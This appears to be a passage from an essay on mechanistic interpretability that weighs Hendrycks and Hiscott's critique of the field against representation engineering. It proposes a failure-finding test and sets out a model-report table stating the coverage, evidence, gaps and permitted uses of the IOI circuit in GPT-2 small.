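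In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are sceptical of mechanistic interpretability as a whole. They argue that a modern model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave out nearly all of that information, starting with the unusual cases where the risks often lie. They add that the field has a poor record. For example, a months-long study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, identified components for one task, but these worked less well after a slight change in format. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons and strengthen or weaken those patterns to change the model's behaviour.

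Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about unusual cases fits much of the evidence on circuits. The IOI account leaves out the network's errors, and low-dimensional proxies for bracket matching leave out what the network needs for unfamiliar sequences. But a short explanation does not always lose the unusual cases, since the one-line formula for the bracket signal predicts two kinds of rare failure. An explanation of one behaviour also doesn't have to compress the whole model. Representation engineering faces the same difficulty, because it finds its patterns in a sample of inputs and may miss whatever that sample lacks. The edit to Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports both sides, because it is a practical success for the study of model internals, but its method was closer to the one they recommend than to tracing a circuit.

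Critics say the field's track record should decide how much attention it gets. In a good test, one team would use a circuit explanation to list inputs on which it expects a large dense model to fail. Other teams would spend the same amount of time searching for failures with random sampling and representation engineering. If the circuit team repeatedly found rare, serious failures that the others missed, the critique would be much weaker. If it kept missing failures that the others found, the critique would be right about the use that matters most for safety, which is finding failures.

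### A model report

Anyone who publishes a partial explanation can spare its users much of this argument by stating what it covers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that produces the same outputs as the model from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's activations. They define the second kind relative to a stated distribution of inputs. A report should therefore name the inputs and give separate evidence for outputs and internal steps. For the published IOI circuit, it could look like this:

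| Entry | IOI circuit in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Claim | 26 attention heads at stated token positions detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the other name. |
| Range tested | Sentences from 15 templates, with one repeated name and names of one token each. |
| Test method | Every other head outputs its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. All MLPs keep running. |
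| Outputs, familiar sentences | The circuit matches 99.5% of the network's correct answers and 15.2% of its errors. With resampling, it matches 91.2% and 40.6%. |
| Outputs, both names repeated | The average margin for the correct name is 2.12 in the network and 2.72 in the circuit. With a third mention of the correct name, the margins are 1.23 and 3.17. |
| Internal steps | The copying heads' weights put the right name in the top five over 95% of the time. Changing the position signal moves the network's average margin from 3.55 to −0.99. |
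| Worst cases | With resampling from unrelated sentences, the circuit answers "them" where the network answers "Tiffany", a KL divergence of 14.64. |
| Known gaps | The account does not explain the MLPs, the effect of the object on errors, or why the signal against the repeated subject is usually stronger. Someone has to mark the position of the repeated subject by hand. |
| Permitted uses | Suggesting experiments. Proposing inputs that may break the network, with each one run on the full network. Trying edits on sentences from the templates, with checks for backup heads and for changes to other text. |
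| Uses that need more evidence | Warning of wrong answers. The position signal may help, but Huang and colleagues tested this on a different model. |
| Excluded uses | Predicting the network's errors by running the circuit alone. Claiming that the network will not give a certain kind of answer. |
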